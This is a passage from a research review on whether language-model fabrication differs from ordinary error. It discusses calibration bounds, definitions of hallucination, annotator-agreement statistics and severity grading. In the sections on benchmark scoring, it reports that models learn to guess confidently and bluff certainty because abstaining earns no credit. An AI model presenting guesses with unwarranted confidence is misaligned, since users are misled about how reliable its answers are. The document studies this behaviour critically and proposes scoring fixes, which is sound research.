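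Luck matters much less when there are many possible answers. If a random guess had one chance in a thousand of being right, as it might for a surname, 30 attempts would produce a false semantic illusion only 3% of the time. So the objection is serious for months, years within a narrow range and questions with a few obvious candidates, but weak for most names.

But the success rates on semantic illusions were low. On the median question, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Random guessing among the twelve months would get two or three right on average. The models may remember the answers weakly and recall them only with some wordings, but on some questions they may also have been guessing.

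Kim and colleagues measured whether the paraphrases gave away the right answer by making it more probable, and found that on average they did not. The labels were also fairly stable, since ten paraphrases produced much the same labels as all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8). Neither check rules out luck, because a model can guess correctly without hints, and a question with few possible answers will quite reliably be labelled a semantic illusion.

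The label for expressed uncertainty has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues separate uncertainty from hallucination because a doubtful answer warns the reader. But they label the whole question, and they count it as uncertain if the model says "I don't know" under any test condition and never gives the right answer. The model may still have answered the original question with "April" and no warning. Under the HalluScoring rule, which applies to individual answers, that reply is a hallucination.

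The researchers also found that the uncertainty-based methods gave their highest hallucination scores to cases of expressed uncertainty, which they consider a failure. Whether it is one depends on the original answer. If that answer already contained a warning, flagging it is of little use. But a user would want a flag on a flat "April" from a model that would have admitted ignorance under another instruction.

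Kim and colleagues accept that the labels depend on the prompts they tried, and call them "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties". Adding prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they present the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible. That is reasonable for choosing a remedy, since somebody who gets the right answer by rephrasing a question may not need a search engine, though they still need a way to recognize which answer is right.

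The reply doesn't justify the stronger reading, on which a semantic illusion is an error about a fact the model knows and a confabulation is an error about one it doesn't. A lucky guess can make a model appear to know something it doesn't, and a model may also hold information that none of the tested prompts brings out. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activations to look for such information.

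## The view that fabrication is ordinary error

Some researchers argue that an invented date and a misremembered one are the same kind of mistake. They argue from the statistics of training, the definition of hallucination, or the way models produce text. Most researchers who study transcripts, translations, summaries and answers assume that there is a line between ordinary error and fabrication, though they disagree about where it is.

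### Hallucination as misclassification

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations, by which they mean any plausible falsehoods, "originate simply as errors in binary classification", or sorting items into two classes. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

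Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect be able to tell valid statements from errors, so writing is at least as hard as judging. To make this precise, they turn a language model into a classifier:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the body of text from which the training data comes contains only valid ones.
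2. Build a test in which half the items come from that body of text and half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.

The model's rate of generating errors, err, then has a lower bound:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the body of text those statements make up.

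The classifier can go wrong in two ways. It may accept an error, which happens when the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier may also reject valid statements because the model gives each of them a low probability, at most |V|/|E| in total. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the body of text, so any of that probability not assigned to valid statements must go to errors.

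V and E contain the possible answers to each question. Suppose 100 clinics each moved on some day of a 365-day year, and people ask equally often when each one moved. The dates follow no pattern, and the training data gives them for 80 of the clinics. A model answers correctly for those 80 and gives every date a probability of 1/365 for the other 20.

Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date for the 20 unknown clinics, including the right ones. Those right dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

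If the model instead answers "I don't know" for the 20 clinics, it makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the model is no longer calibrated. The body of text always gives a date, so δ rises to 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate either. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit the claim of inevitability to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. These models tend to be calibrated because, whenever δ is not zero, rescaling their probabilities would improve their predictions of the training text.

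### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows what share of the facts is missing from the training data, so Kalai and colleagues estimate it by the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the dated statements in the training data concern a clinic mentioned nowhere else, the next such statement from the same body of text has about a one-in-five chance of concerning a clinic new to the model. They conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of such facts.

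The errors in the proof concern facts that never appeared in the training data. The number of singletons only indicates how many such facts there are, and a model may have memorized every singleton.

With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, the full bound for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term matters a lot when there are few examples. For a calibrated model that generates dates, with a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million, but no useful minimum with ten thousand.

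Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates that paper's result that calibrated models must hallucinate from its result that they do so at roughly the rate of missing facts. One form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, but a further assumption about probabilities avoids this.

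The case against treating fabrication as a separate kind of output is strong here, because the same inequality covers misspellings, miscounted letters and invented birthdays, and its proof requires no special mechanism for invention. Models rarely misspell words because valid spellings are easy to tell from invalid ones, and they often get obscure birthdays wrong because no pattern separates the right date from the other 364.

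However, the proof assumes that the training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound therefore also applies if hallucination is defined as output that is not grounded in the training data, because a false statement cannot be grounded in text that is entirely true. With real data, the two definitions differ on mistakes learned from the text, such as the misprinted "April", but the assumption excludes those cases.

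### Why scoring rewards a guess

Developers train base models further to make chatbots, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident guessing survives this training because of how benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess about the clinic has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a month picked at random earns an average of 1/12 of a point, so under this rule a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses.

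"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The paper argues that adding more tests for hallucination would not help much if developers continue to compete on benchmarks like these.

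They propose that each question state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 0.5 the penalty is one point, so the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average and the model scores higher by abstaining. At 0.9 the penalty is nine points. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

This account also weakens the case for using confidence to define fabrication. The usual scoring favors a confident answer whether a model has a faint memory of the clinic's move or none at all, although the size of the expected reward differs.

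### One definition for every task

Liu and colleagues define hallucination in a way that leads to a similar position. In their scheme, an evaluator must specify a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world available to the model; and a rule for conflicts between sources. The evaluator then splits the output into claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. The output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false, whether the model garbled a fact or made one up.

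Their Sherlock Holmes example, in which a model contradicts a passage about Holmes's address, shows how much the result of their scheme depends on the reference. The table applies the scheme to the model's reply and to the obvious alternative.

| Claim | The passage decides | The real world decides |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character. | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address. | False | True |
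| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. | True | False, if taken literally |

The model's reply is a hallucination only if the evaluator treats the passage as the standard of truth. The model saw the same passage in both cases, so the change in label comes entirely from what the evaluator chooses to count as true.

The scheme handles invention less well. In another of their examples, a user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the claims about Freedstadt false but the population claim unknown, because no source gives a figure.

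The reply as a whole still counts as a hallucination because it names Freedstadt as the capital. But if the model had given only the population, no claim would have been false and the answer would not be a hallucination under the definition, even though the figure of two million is as clearly invented as the capital's name.

An unsupported addition counts as false only if the evaluator treats the reference as complete, so that anything it omits is untrue. Liu and colleagues do this in their summarization example, where they describe the source article as "a complete and authoritative description of the events". Both false claims in that example contradict the article, so the example doesn't test an addition. If the clinic's notice were treated as complete, the claim about the expired lease would be false. Otherwise, the claim's truth would be unknown and the summary could pass.

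Treating a document as complete also makes a denial true whenever the document doesn't mention its subject. The notice doesn't mention a café, so "The new building has a café" would be false and "The new building has no café" would be true, although the program had no basis for either. Under the same rule, a summary stating that a patient has no allergies would count as true if the doctor's note didn't mention allergies, even though that invention could be dangerous.

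Whether to count unknown claims, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, is mostly a choice that evaluators must state, as Liu and colleagues ask them to. Someone checking a summary may want every addition flagged, while someone checking an encyclopedia answer may not want to penalize a claim merely because one database lacks it. But counting only false claims is a flaw in a definition meant to cover every task. Under that definition, anyone who wants to catch unsupported additions has to pretend that the document is complete, so that anything it omits is false. Counting unknown claims too, for tasks that require support, would solve the problem without accepting invented denials as true.

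The scheme works best in a fully specified world. In chess, for example, the board and the rules determine whether White can capture the black queen in one move. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary question answering has no such complete reference, and suggest using a bounded one, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. With that reference, the scheme would probably classify an invented detail about an obscure clinic as unknown.

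They do separate hallucination from some other errors. An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button missing from the web page is hallucinating, whereas one that sees the page correctly but picks a bad action is making a planning error. They also exclude "incentive" errors, in which a model may register its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. But their formal definition can't exclude these errors, because it depends only on whether a claim is false, so a false date counts as a hallucination even if the model was bluffing.

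Kalai and colleagues explain much hallucination by such incentives, but Liu and colleagues reply that better calibration would not be enough. An agent whose picture of a page lacks a button might admit that it is unsure how to proceed. This would avoid a false claim, but the form would still be unsent.

### The same process for true and false outputs

A more radical objection is that "hallucination" doesn't name anything that happens in a model. Suppose the correct answer is March, and a model gives April a probability of 0.5, March 0.3 and June 0.2. The model computes the same probabilities whether the software then draws "March" or "April". Only the random draw differs, so the wrong answer involves no malfunction that is absent when the answer is right.

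The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater would drop the word "hallucination" because a model produces true and false answers by the same process. Fisher (2024), in a published reply, describes their view that systems such as ChatGPT are neither lying nor hallucinating but "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. On this view, the label fits a correct answer as well as a false one, because the model produced both without regard for truth. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting", even as metaphors.

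Fisher agrees that models can bullshit but denies that they inevitably do. By her definition, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without having assessed the content for truth or falsity. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a misstep at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and onlookers laughing. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of the incident. Fisher concedes that other users could still get false stories, so the change was probably not a reliable check, but it illustrates what a check could do.

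By her definition, a system that looks up its answer is not bullshitting, even if the source is poor and the answer false. Suppose one chatbot copies "April" from a web page with a misprint, and another generates "April" without consulting anything. The first error comes from unreliable fact-finding and the second from free generation. This difference in process is real, but it doesn't quite separate error from fabrication, because it groups a model that correctly names Paris as the capital of France without checking with one that invents the garden party.

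Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks Fisher and other critics have not fully answered the argument on its own terms. He objects that the argument has implausible implications and that its broader aims are incoherent.

The argument from the random draw shows that a wrong answer need not differ internally from a right one to the same question, but not that all questions put the model in the same state. A model trained on many reports of the clinic's move might give March nearly all the probability, while a model trained on none might spread it over twelve months. Somebody could draw the line between those states rather than between true and false outputs. If the second model then answered "March" by chance, that would be as much a fabrication as "April".

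### Evidence that could decide

People who distinguish fabrication from ordinary error can accept the mathematics and keep the distinction. Errors with the same statistical origin may still respond to different treatments, just as worn brakes and drunk driving call for different remedies even though all car crashes obey the same laws of motion.

Examples from Kalai and colleagues suggest that different errors have different remedies. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and correctly counted one. Reasoning can't produce an arbitrary birthday that was missing from the training data, so the model has to look it up or abstain. Further training can remove some errors copied from bad data, such as common misconceptions. The gap that Kim and colleagues found between correcting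 semantic illusions and correcting confabulations also suggests that remedies differ.

Fabrication and ordinary error could need different remedies and still differ only in degree. A fact may appear in the training data never, once, ten times or a thousand times, and the chance of recovering it by rephrasing the question may rise smoothly with the number of appearances. Errors about the rarest and the most common facts would then need different remedies, even with no boundary between them. The table lists tests that could distinguish a gradual change from a sharp boundary.

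| Test on wrong outputs | Result that favors one kind | Result that favors two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how strongly each output depended on the input or on stored knowledge | One continuous range | Two clusters with few cases between them |
| Weaken the influence of the input or of a stored fact | Every type of error changes in the same way | One type changes and the other hardly does |
| Predict which remedy will work on new errors | The model's confidence predicts as well as the labels | The labels improve on confidence alone |

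Comparisons of error and fabrication have to match outputs for difficulty and wording. Otherwise an apparent difference between the two might only reflect a difference between famous and obscure subjects, or between short and long answers. Evidence that false and correct recall overlap inside the model would also count against treating fabrication as a separate kind.

These tests cannot refute Liu and colleagues' definition, because it is a decision to use one word for all false claims. But if the errors fell into two clear clusters, developers would have a reason to record more about each error than that one word. The results may also vary by task, since a recording can influence each word of a transcript, while a chatbot may have only the question and what it learned in training.

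## Do annotators agree on the line?

Every definition described so far needs people to apply it. If trained annotators who share a definition and see the same outputs cannot agree on which ones are fabricated, the line may depend on the annotator rather than the outputs. Agreement would not prove that the line marks a real difference between outputs, because people can learn to apply an arbitrary rule consistently. Postal clerks will agree almost perfectly on which parcels are "large" if "large" is defined as over two kilograms, although nothing else about a parcel changes at that weight.

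Selecting and training annotators can produce agreement in the same way. Every HalOmi annotator, for example, had passed a test on drawing the line as defined in the guidelines. High agreement among such people is good evidence that the guidelines are clear, but much weaker evidence that they describe two distinct kinds of output.

### Agreement figures from five datasets

Published figures for agreement between annotators range from 0.35 to 0.98. The highest come from question answering, where Alansari and colleagues had two annotators label the answers of 17 models and got a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model. Barański and colleagues report 0.87 for the transcripts in HALAS. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into correct answers and dialogue summaries, then asked two native speakers of each language to classify the errors.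 Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi.

Reported agreement is lower for summarization. In *CLIFF* (2021), experts separated intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and world knowledge, with agreement of 0.35 and 0.45. *UniSumEval* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.60 for fact verification, or checking a summary's content against its source.

| Dataset | Task | What counts as hallucination | Sample | Labels | Agreement |
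|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScore | Question answering | A false claim presented as fact | Questions chosen or written to provoke hallucinations | Hallucination or not | κ = 0.94 to 0.98 |
| HALAS | Transcription | Words with no counterpart in the sound | Recordings on which seven models disagreed most | Marked words, with separate tags for loops | κ = 0.87 |
| Halluverse-M3 | Answers and dialogue summaries | Content that the original text does not support | One inserted error per text | Entity, relation, sentence or none | κ = 0.74 to 0.83 |
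| UniSumEval | Summarization | Content that the source does not support | Machine summaries | Supported or not | α = 0.60 |
| CLIFF | Summarization | Content that the article does not support | Machine summaries | Intrinsic, extrinsic or world knowledge | 0.35 and 0.45 |

The annotators were given different samples and different choices, and both affect the figures in the table. The table therefore doesn't reliably show that the line is sharper in question answering than in summarization.

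### How the sample changes kappa

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 transcripts and agree on 92 of them. If each marks eight transcripts as fabricated and they have four in common, chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.853. Kappa is then 0.067/0.147, or 0.46. If each marks 50 and they have 46 in common, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42/0.5, or 0.84.

The annotators disagree about eight transcripts in both cases, and both kappas are correct. But the annotators disagree with half of each other's marks when fabrications are rare, and with only four in 50 when fabrications are common. A kappa from a sample with many fabrications is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a single mark in ordinary use.

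HALAS is such a sample. Barański and colleagues don't state whether they computed kappa over whole outputs or over marked words. If they used whole outputs, 30.9% of which contained hallucinations on average, chance agreement would be about 0.57, and a kappa of 0.87 would mean that the annotators agreed on about 94% of outputs. With the same raw agreement and hallucinations in only 5% of outputs, kappa would be about 0.4. The actual kappa would probably be higher, since an ordinary sample would contain many clean transcripts that nobody disputes. But to keep kappa at 0.87, the annotators would have to agree on nearly 99% of outputs.

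The HALAS annotators also excluded recordings with overlapping speakers or mostly foreign speech, which removed some of the hardest cases. Their agreement of 0.87 is still impressive for difficult audio. It shows that people can apply "no phonetic correspondence" consistently to a single voice speaking English.

*CrossHallu* (2026) compares labels from GPT-4o with those of a human expert on 180 answers, half of them hallucinated according to GPT-4o. The two agreed on 91.1%, for a kappa of 0.82. AC1, a statistic that rare labels distort less, was also 0.82, and the paper takes the match as proof that the share of hallucinations had not distorted kappa. But the two statistics correct for nearly the same level of chance agreement, about 0.5, whenever the labels are evenly split. Balancing the sample therefore guaranteed the match, so the match cannot show what kappa would be where hallucinations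 are rare.

### What the highest figures measure

The figures for HalluScore come from a sample similarly rich in hallucinations, in which one model, Noon, hallucinated on 85% of the questions. Its annotators also had an easier job than most, because they compared short answers, averaging between five and 25 words depending on the model, with a verified correct answer and the evidence for it. Two annotators who know that the schistosomiasis worm was discovered in 1851, for example, will rarely disagree about whether "1861" is wrong.

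The guidelines separate hallucination from error by whether the model expresses doubt. But annotators had only two labels, and Alansari and Luqman told them to label cautious answers "no hallucination", the same as correct ones. The kappa therefore mostly reflects agreement about which answers are right.

High overall agreement can be weak evidence that annotators agree on the line. In an invented set of 1,000 answers, 600 are confidently false, 380 are correct and 20 are false but hesitant. If the annotators agree on the first 980 and each toss a coin for every hesitant answer, they will agree on about 990 answers, and kappa will be about 0.98. That would match the top of the published range, even though they guessed in every case where an error might not be a hallucination. The real annotators presumably did better than guess, but the published figures can't show it.

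Abdaljalil and colleagues come closer to testing the distinction between error and fabrication. Their "entity" and "relation" errors change a detail in the original text, such as a name or the order of events, while their "sentence" errors add a statement that corresponds to nothing in it. For the clinic's notice, "The clinic moved to Harrow Street in March" would be an entity error, and a sentence about a new café would be a sentence error.

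The native speakers saw each original beside its edited version, so they could find the error by comparing the two. The model that made the edits had instructions to produce one type of error, with a definition and examples. Borderline cases must have been rarer than in natural output, where nobody plans an error to fit a category. The lower figures for Turkish and Hindi may also mostly reflect disagreement about grammar rather than hallucination, because annotators had to reject ungrammatical edits, which were more common in those languages.

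The kappa of 0.83 in English therefore shows that people can tell a changed detail from an added statement when each text contains a clear example of one or the other, but models' own errors may not fit so clearly into either category.

### FaithBench

The annotators for Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, faced harder material. They checked summaries by ten language models of passages on which most of the summaries had split automatic hallucination detectors. There were 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, and about half had published on the subject at leading conferences. They marked spans in each summary and gave every span one of three labels:

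- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if neither the passage nor the facts support it.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, so that the answer may depend on whom you ask.

A summary with no marked spans was labeled "consistent". The labels can still conflict. In an example from the paper, a passage states that water has a smell, so the statement "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination even though it is true. The passage contradicts the statement, which suggests "unwanted", but world knowledge supports it, which suggests "benign".

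In a pilot on 30 summaries, some annotators didn't know the European sports terms in the passages, and some passages contradicted themselves. Bao and colleagues removed the faulty passages and eventually kept 660 summaries of 66 passages.

At least two annotators, and usually three, labeled each summary in two rounds. In the first round they worked alone, and agreement was sometimes as low as 0, the level expected by chance. In the second they discussed their disagreements, and were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement rose considerably. Bao and colleagues attribute the low first-round agreement to the difficulty of the task, since even experienced professionals miss hallucinations. That is plausible, because an annotator who missed a hallucination can correct the label once a colleague points to the sentence. But discussion may also favor the more persuasive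 person, so the resulting labels are not independent judgments.

The published alphas, which presumably describe the labels after discussion, fall when the gray-area labels are included. Alpha is 0.748 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" classes alone, 0.679 when benign hallucinations count as consistent, and 0.58 when "questionable" becomes a third class. The 0.748 somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes the gray-area cases, which are the most open to dispute.

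The calculation also hides some disagreement, because each annotator's label for a summary was the worst label they gave any span in it. If one annotator marked only the sentence about the clinic's café as "unwanted" and another marked only the one about its pharmacy's move, they would count as agreeing about the summary.

The models' scores depend heavily on what counts as a hallucination. The table gives each model's share of summaries with at least one hallucination, and its rank among the ten, under three definitions.

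| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5th) | 59% (4th) | 66% (joint 2nd) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls furthest in the ranking because benign additions were the worst fault in 21% of its summaries. The ranking depends as much on whether readers want added background as on the models. Someone who wants it might prefer Claude's summaries to Gemini's, but a doctor reading a colleague's note would not.

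These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the sample holds only hard cases and some of its passages were traps, such as a text combining two unrelated people in the same profession. There are only about 60 summaries per model, and on the strictest count Claude differs from the model ranked just above it by a single summary. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors or different ones. These limits affect the rates far more than they affect the finding about the line. Specialists using the same definitions needed a discussion to agree, and they agreed least about the borderline cases.

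### The figures nobody publishes

FaithBench is unusual in reporting a first round that went badly. Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 64 evaluations and, using thresholds they chose themselves, found high agreement in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. The other 27 gave no figure. Of those, one used a single annotator per example, so it had no agreement to report, and seven did not state how many annotators they had.

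Authors have a reason to leave out a low agreement figure, since a reviewer may take it as a sign of careless work and reject the paper. Schmidtová and colleagues ask reviewers not to reject a paper just because agreement is low, since the task may be subjective. The bias from missing figures could be large. Only about one in 20 of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement found it to be low. If agreement was also low in every evaluation that could have reported it but didn't, the share would be 28 in 63, or 44%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because some authors don't bother to measure agreement.

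Even high agreement would be hard to interpret in the 11 papers where the basis for judgment was unclear, and 18 of the evaluations did not present their guidelines. One paper's scale assigned a 1 if anything was incorrect, with the note that "gibberish also gets this". Two annotators could agree perfectly under that rule without distinguishing error from fabrication.

The survey itself has no agreement figure. One author read each paper, and two others later rechecked the entries, because having everyone read everything would have taken too long.

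### Rewriting, and looking twice

Some disagreement comes from the way annotators record their judgments. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to correct false answers instead of marking them. They took 150 Chinese questions and answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which annotators had already highlighted hallucinated spans. Forty participants edited the answers in a word processor that tracked their changes, producing four corrected versions of each answer. The researchers assumed that participants considered the text they deleted to be hallucinated.

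Agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting. On average, all four rewriters deleted the same 157 tokens per answer, whereas all the highlighters agreed on only 30. In one answer, a majority of highlighters marked only the first two characters of the three-character Chinese word for "producer", which rewriters couldn't do because they had to leave a readable sentence. Highlighters were also inconsistent about whether to mark percent signs and brackets.

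These figures can't be compared with kappas because they are the average share of annotator pairs who treated a token the same way, with no correction for chance. Two people tossing a coin for each token would score 0.5, so the figure for highlighting is worse than guessing, which is hard to believe of people reading the same answer. The two groups also differed in more than method. The highlighters were different people, sometimes six to an answer, and used Wikipedia, while the rewriters used Google or GPT-4o. Six people are less likely to agree unanimously than four.

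A deletion also doesn't always mean that the text was false. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The film did win, but Sandberg did not direct it. A participant who changed the title to *Lights Out* had to delete the sentence about the prize, since it would now describe the wrong film. Rewriting may be a good way to find everything that must change in an answer, but it does not show whether the model garbled a fact or invented one.

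A second look at the annotations also helps. For *MQM Re-Annotation* (2026), a study of translation, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues gave an expert a completed set of error marks made by that same expert, another person or an automatic system. The expert could delete, change or add marks. They report that this second pass improved the annotations mostly by finding errors the first had missed.

This result supports Bao and colleagues' explanation of their first round. Two annotators who share the same standard will still disagree if they overlook many errors, so low agreement from a single pass doesn't prove that the line is subjective. But a reviewer who sees earlier marks may accept them, which is why the human expert for *CrossHallu* did not see GPT-4o's labels. Re-annotation is therefore sensible for improving data, but it doesn't reliably measure whether people agree.

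### Whether it is wrong, and what kind of wrong

Most of these figures measure whether annotators agree that something is wrong. Drawing a line between error and fabrication also requires them to agree on which of the two it is. Two annotators might both reject "Harley Street" in a transcript but disagree about whether the model misheard the speaker or invented the name.

For HalluTruthQA, the other dataset in the HalluScoring competition, Alansari and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type. Agreement fell only modestly, which shows that trained assistants can sort errors consistently with a detailed scheme. In speech recognition, the 71% agreement between Atwany and colleagues' two annotators also covers the kind of error, but it is not corrected for chance. In summarization, agreement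 was higher in UniSumEval, where annotators judged support, than in CLIFF, where they judged the kind of error, but the two studies also differed in their annotators and texts.

The clearest test comes from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, August 2026), which published 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators checked each answer and sorted any hallucination into one of five types: "invention" (something not in the image), "mischaracterization" (something in the image that the answer describes wrongly), misread text, miscounting, and a rarely used "other". The first two are very close to fabrication and ordinary error, respectively.

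The answers came from three sources: random outputs of five models, outputs that a language model had preselected to balance the types, and answers in which people had planted a mistake.

| Measure | Random | Preselected | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hallucination | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Which type, when all three annotators saw one | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The rows use different versions of alpha, so they do not show that type is easier to judge than presence. For presence, the researchers fixed chance agreement at one half, so an alpha of 0.41 means that pairs of annotators agreed about 71% of the time. For type, they estimated chance agreement from how often annotators used each label.

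Reading across the rows is safer, because the same annotators labeled all three groups. They agreed most on mistakes that people had planted deliberately, one per answer, with instructions to make them discoverable. The inserted errors in Halluverse-M3 probably raised its kappa for the same reason. Agreement on presence in the models' outputs also varied by language, from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, under the same guidelines.

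Mickus and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for invention and mischaracterization, but they name confusion between the two as one of the main ways annotators' labels differed from the expected ones, particularly for the preselected and human-written answers. Even someone who meant to write an invention could produce what an annotator called a mischaracterization. The agreement figure of 0.43 for random outputs covers all five types, including miscounting and misread text, which should be easier to recognize. Agreement on invention and mischaracterization alone may therefore be even lower, though annotators were evidently not just guessing.

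The written rules allow the confusion because their categories can overlap. An annotator should choose "invention" if the object does not exist in the image and "mischaracterization" if it exists but the answer misdescribes it. In the guidelines' examples, "red bus" is an invention when no bus is visible, and calling a van a "bus" is a mischaracterization. If a model answers "bus" for a photograph that shows a van and no bus, both labels fit. The annotator has to decide whether "bus" referred to the van, much as an annotator of translations has to decide whether a wrong word corresponds to some word in the source.

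Annotators can also agree on the type of error but disagree about which words to mark. In one published example, a model is asked in French what the black sheep in a photograph is doing, and replies that it is grazing with its head down. All three annotators chose "invention", although the language model used as a judge had chosen "mischaracterization". One annotator marked four short spans, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the whole answer.

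## Does severity mark the line?

If fabrications were simply the worst errors, a severity grade would be enough to identify them. Raunak and colleagues came close to this view when they placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation failures, and FaithBench orders its labels from best to worst. On the opposing view, an error's kind is independent of its severity, so an invention can be trivial and an ordinary error, such as a single misheard digit, can be dangerous.

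There are real cases of both harmless and serious fabrications, and of both harmless and serious ordinary errors. Barański and colleagues found "thank you" among the phrases that speech recognizers most often invent. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording of somebody talking about a boy and an umbrella, in whose transcript Whisper added a sentence about killing. The guidelines in *Critical error categories and examples* list a name without capital letters as a harmless slip. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors found a wrong dose, with a severity of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, in a note by an "AI scribe", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note.

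| | Little or no harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Thank you", when nobody said it | "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people" |
| Ordinary error | "The name is john smith" | An improper dose of medication in the treatment plan |

Taylor and colleagues don't explain how the dose went wrong, so it is an ordinary error only if the doctor stated a dose and the software garbled it. Al Sharou and Specia (2022) cite a clearer example in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". This was an ordinary error because the software mistranslated words he had written and didn't add to them.

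These cases rule out the strict claim that every fabrication is serious and no ordinary error is. Fabrications could still be worse on average, but testing that requires severity grades for both kinds of error.

### Five major errors or one non-translation

Many translation researchers grade errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an adaptable framework. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply a version of it to news translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. The translators highlighted each error, chose a category such as mistranslation or addition, and separately chose a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, a minor error is noticeable but not misleading, and a neutral mark records a personal preference.

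The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0 for a neutral mark. The two exceptions are minor punctuation errors, at 0.1 points, and a "non-translation", at 25. Translators use that label when a segment, usually a sentence, is unrelated to its source or too garbled for them to pick out individual errors.

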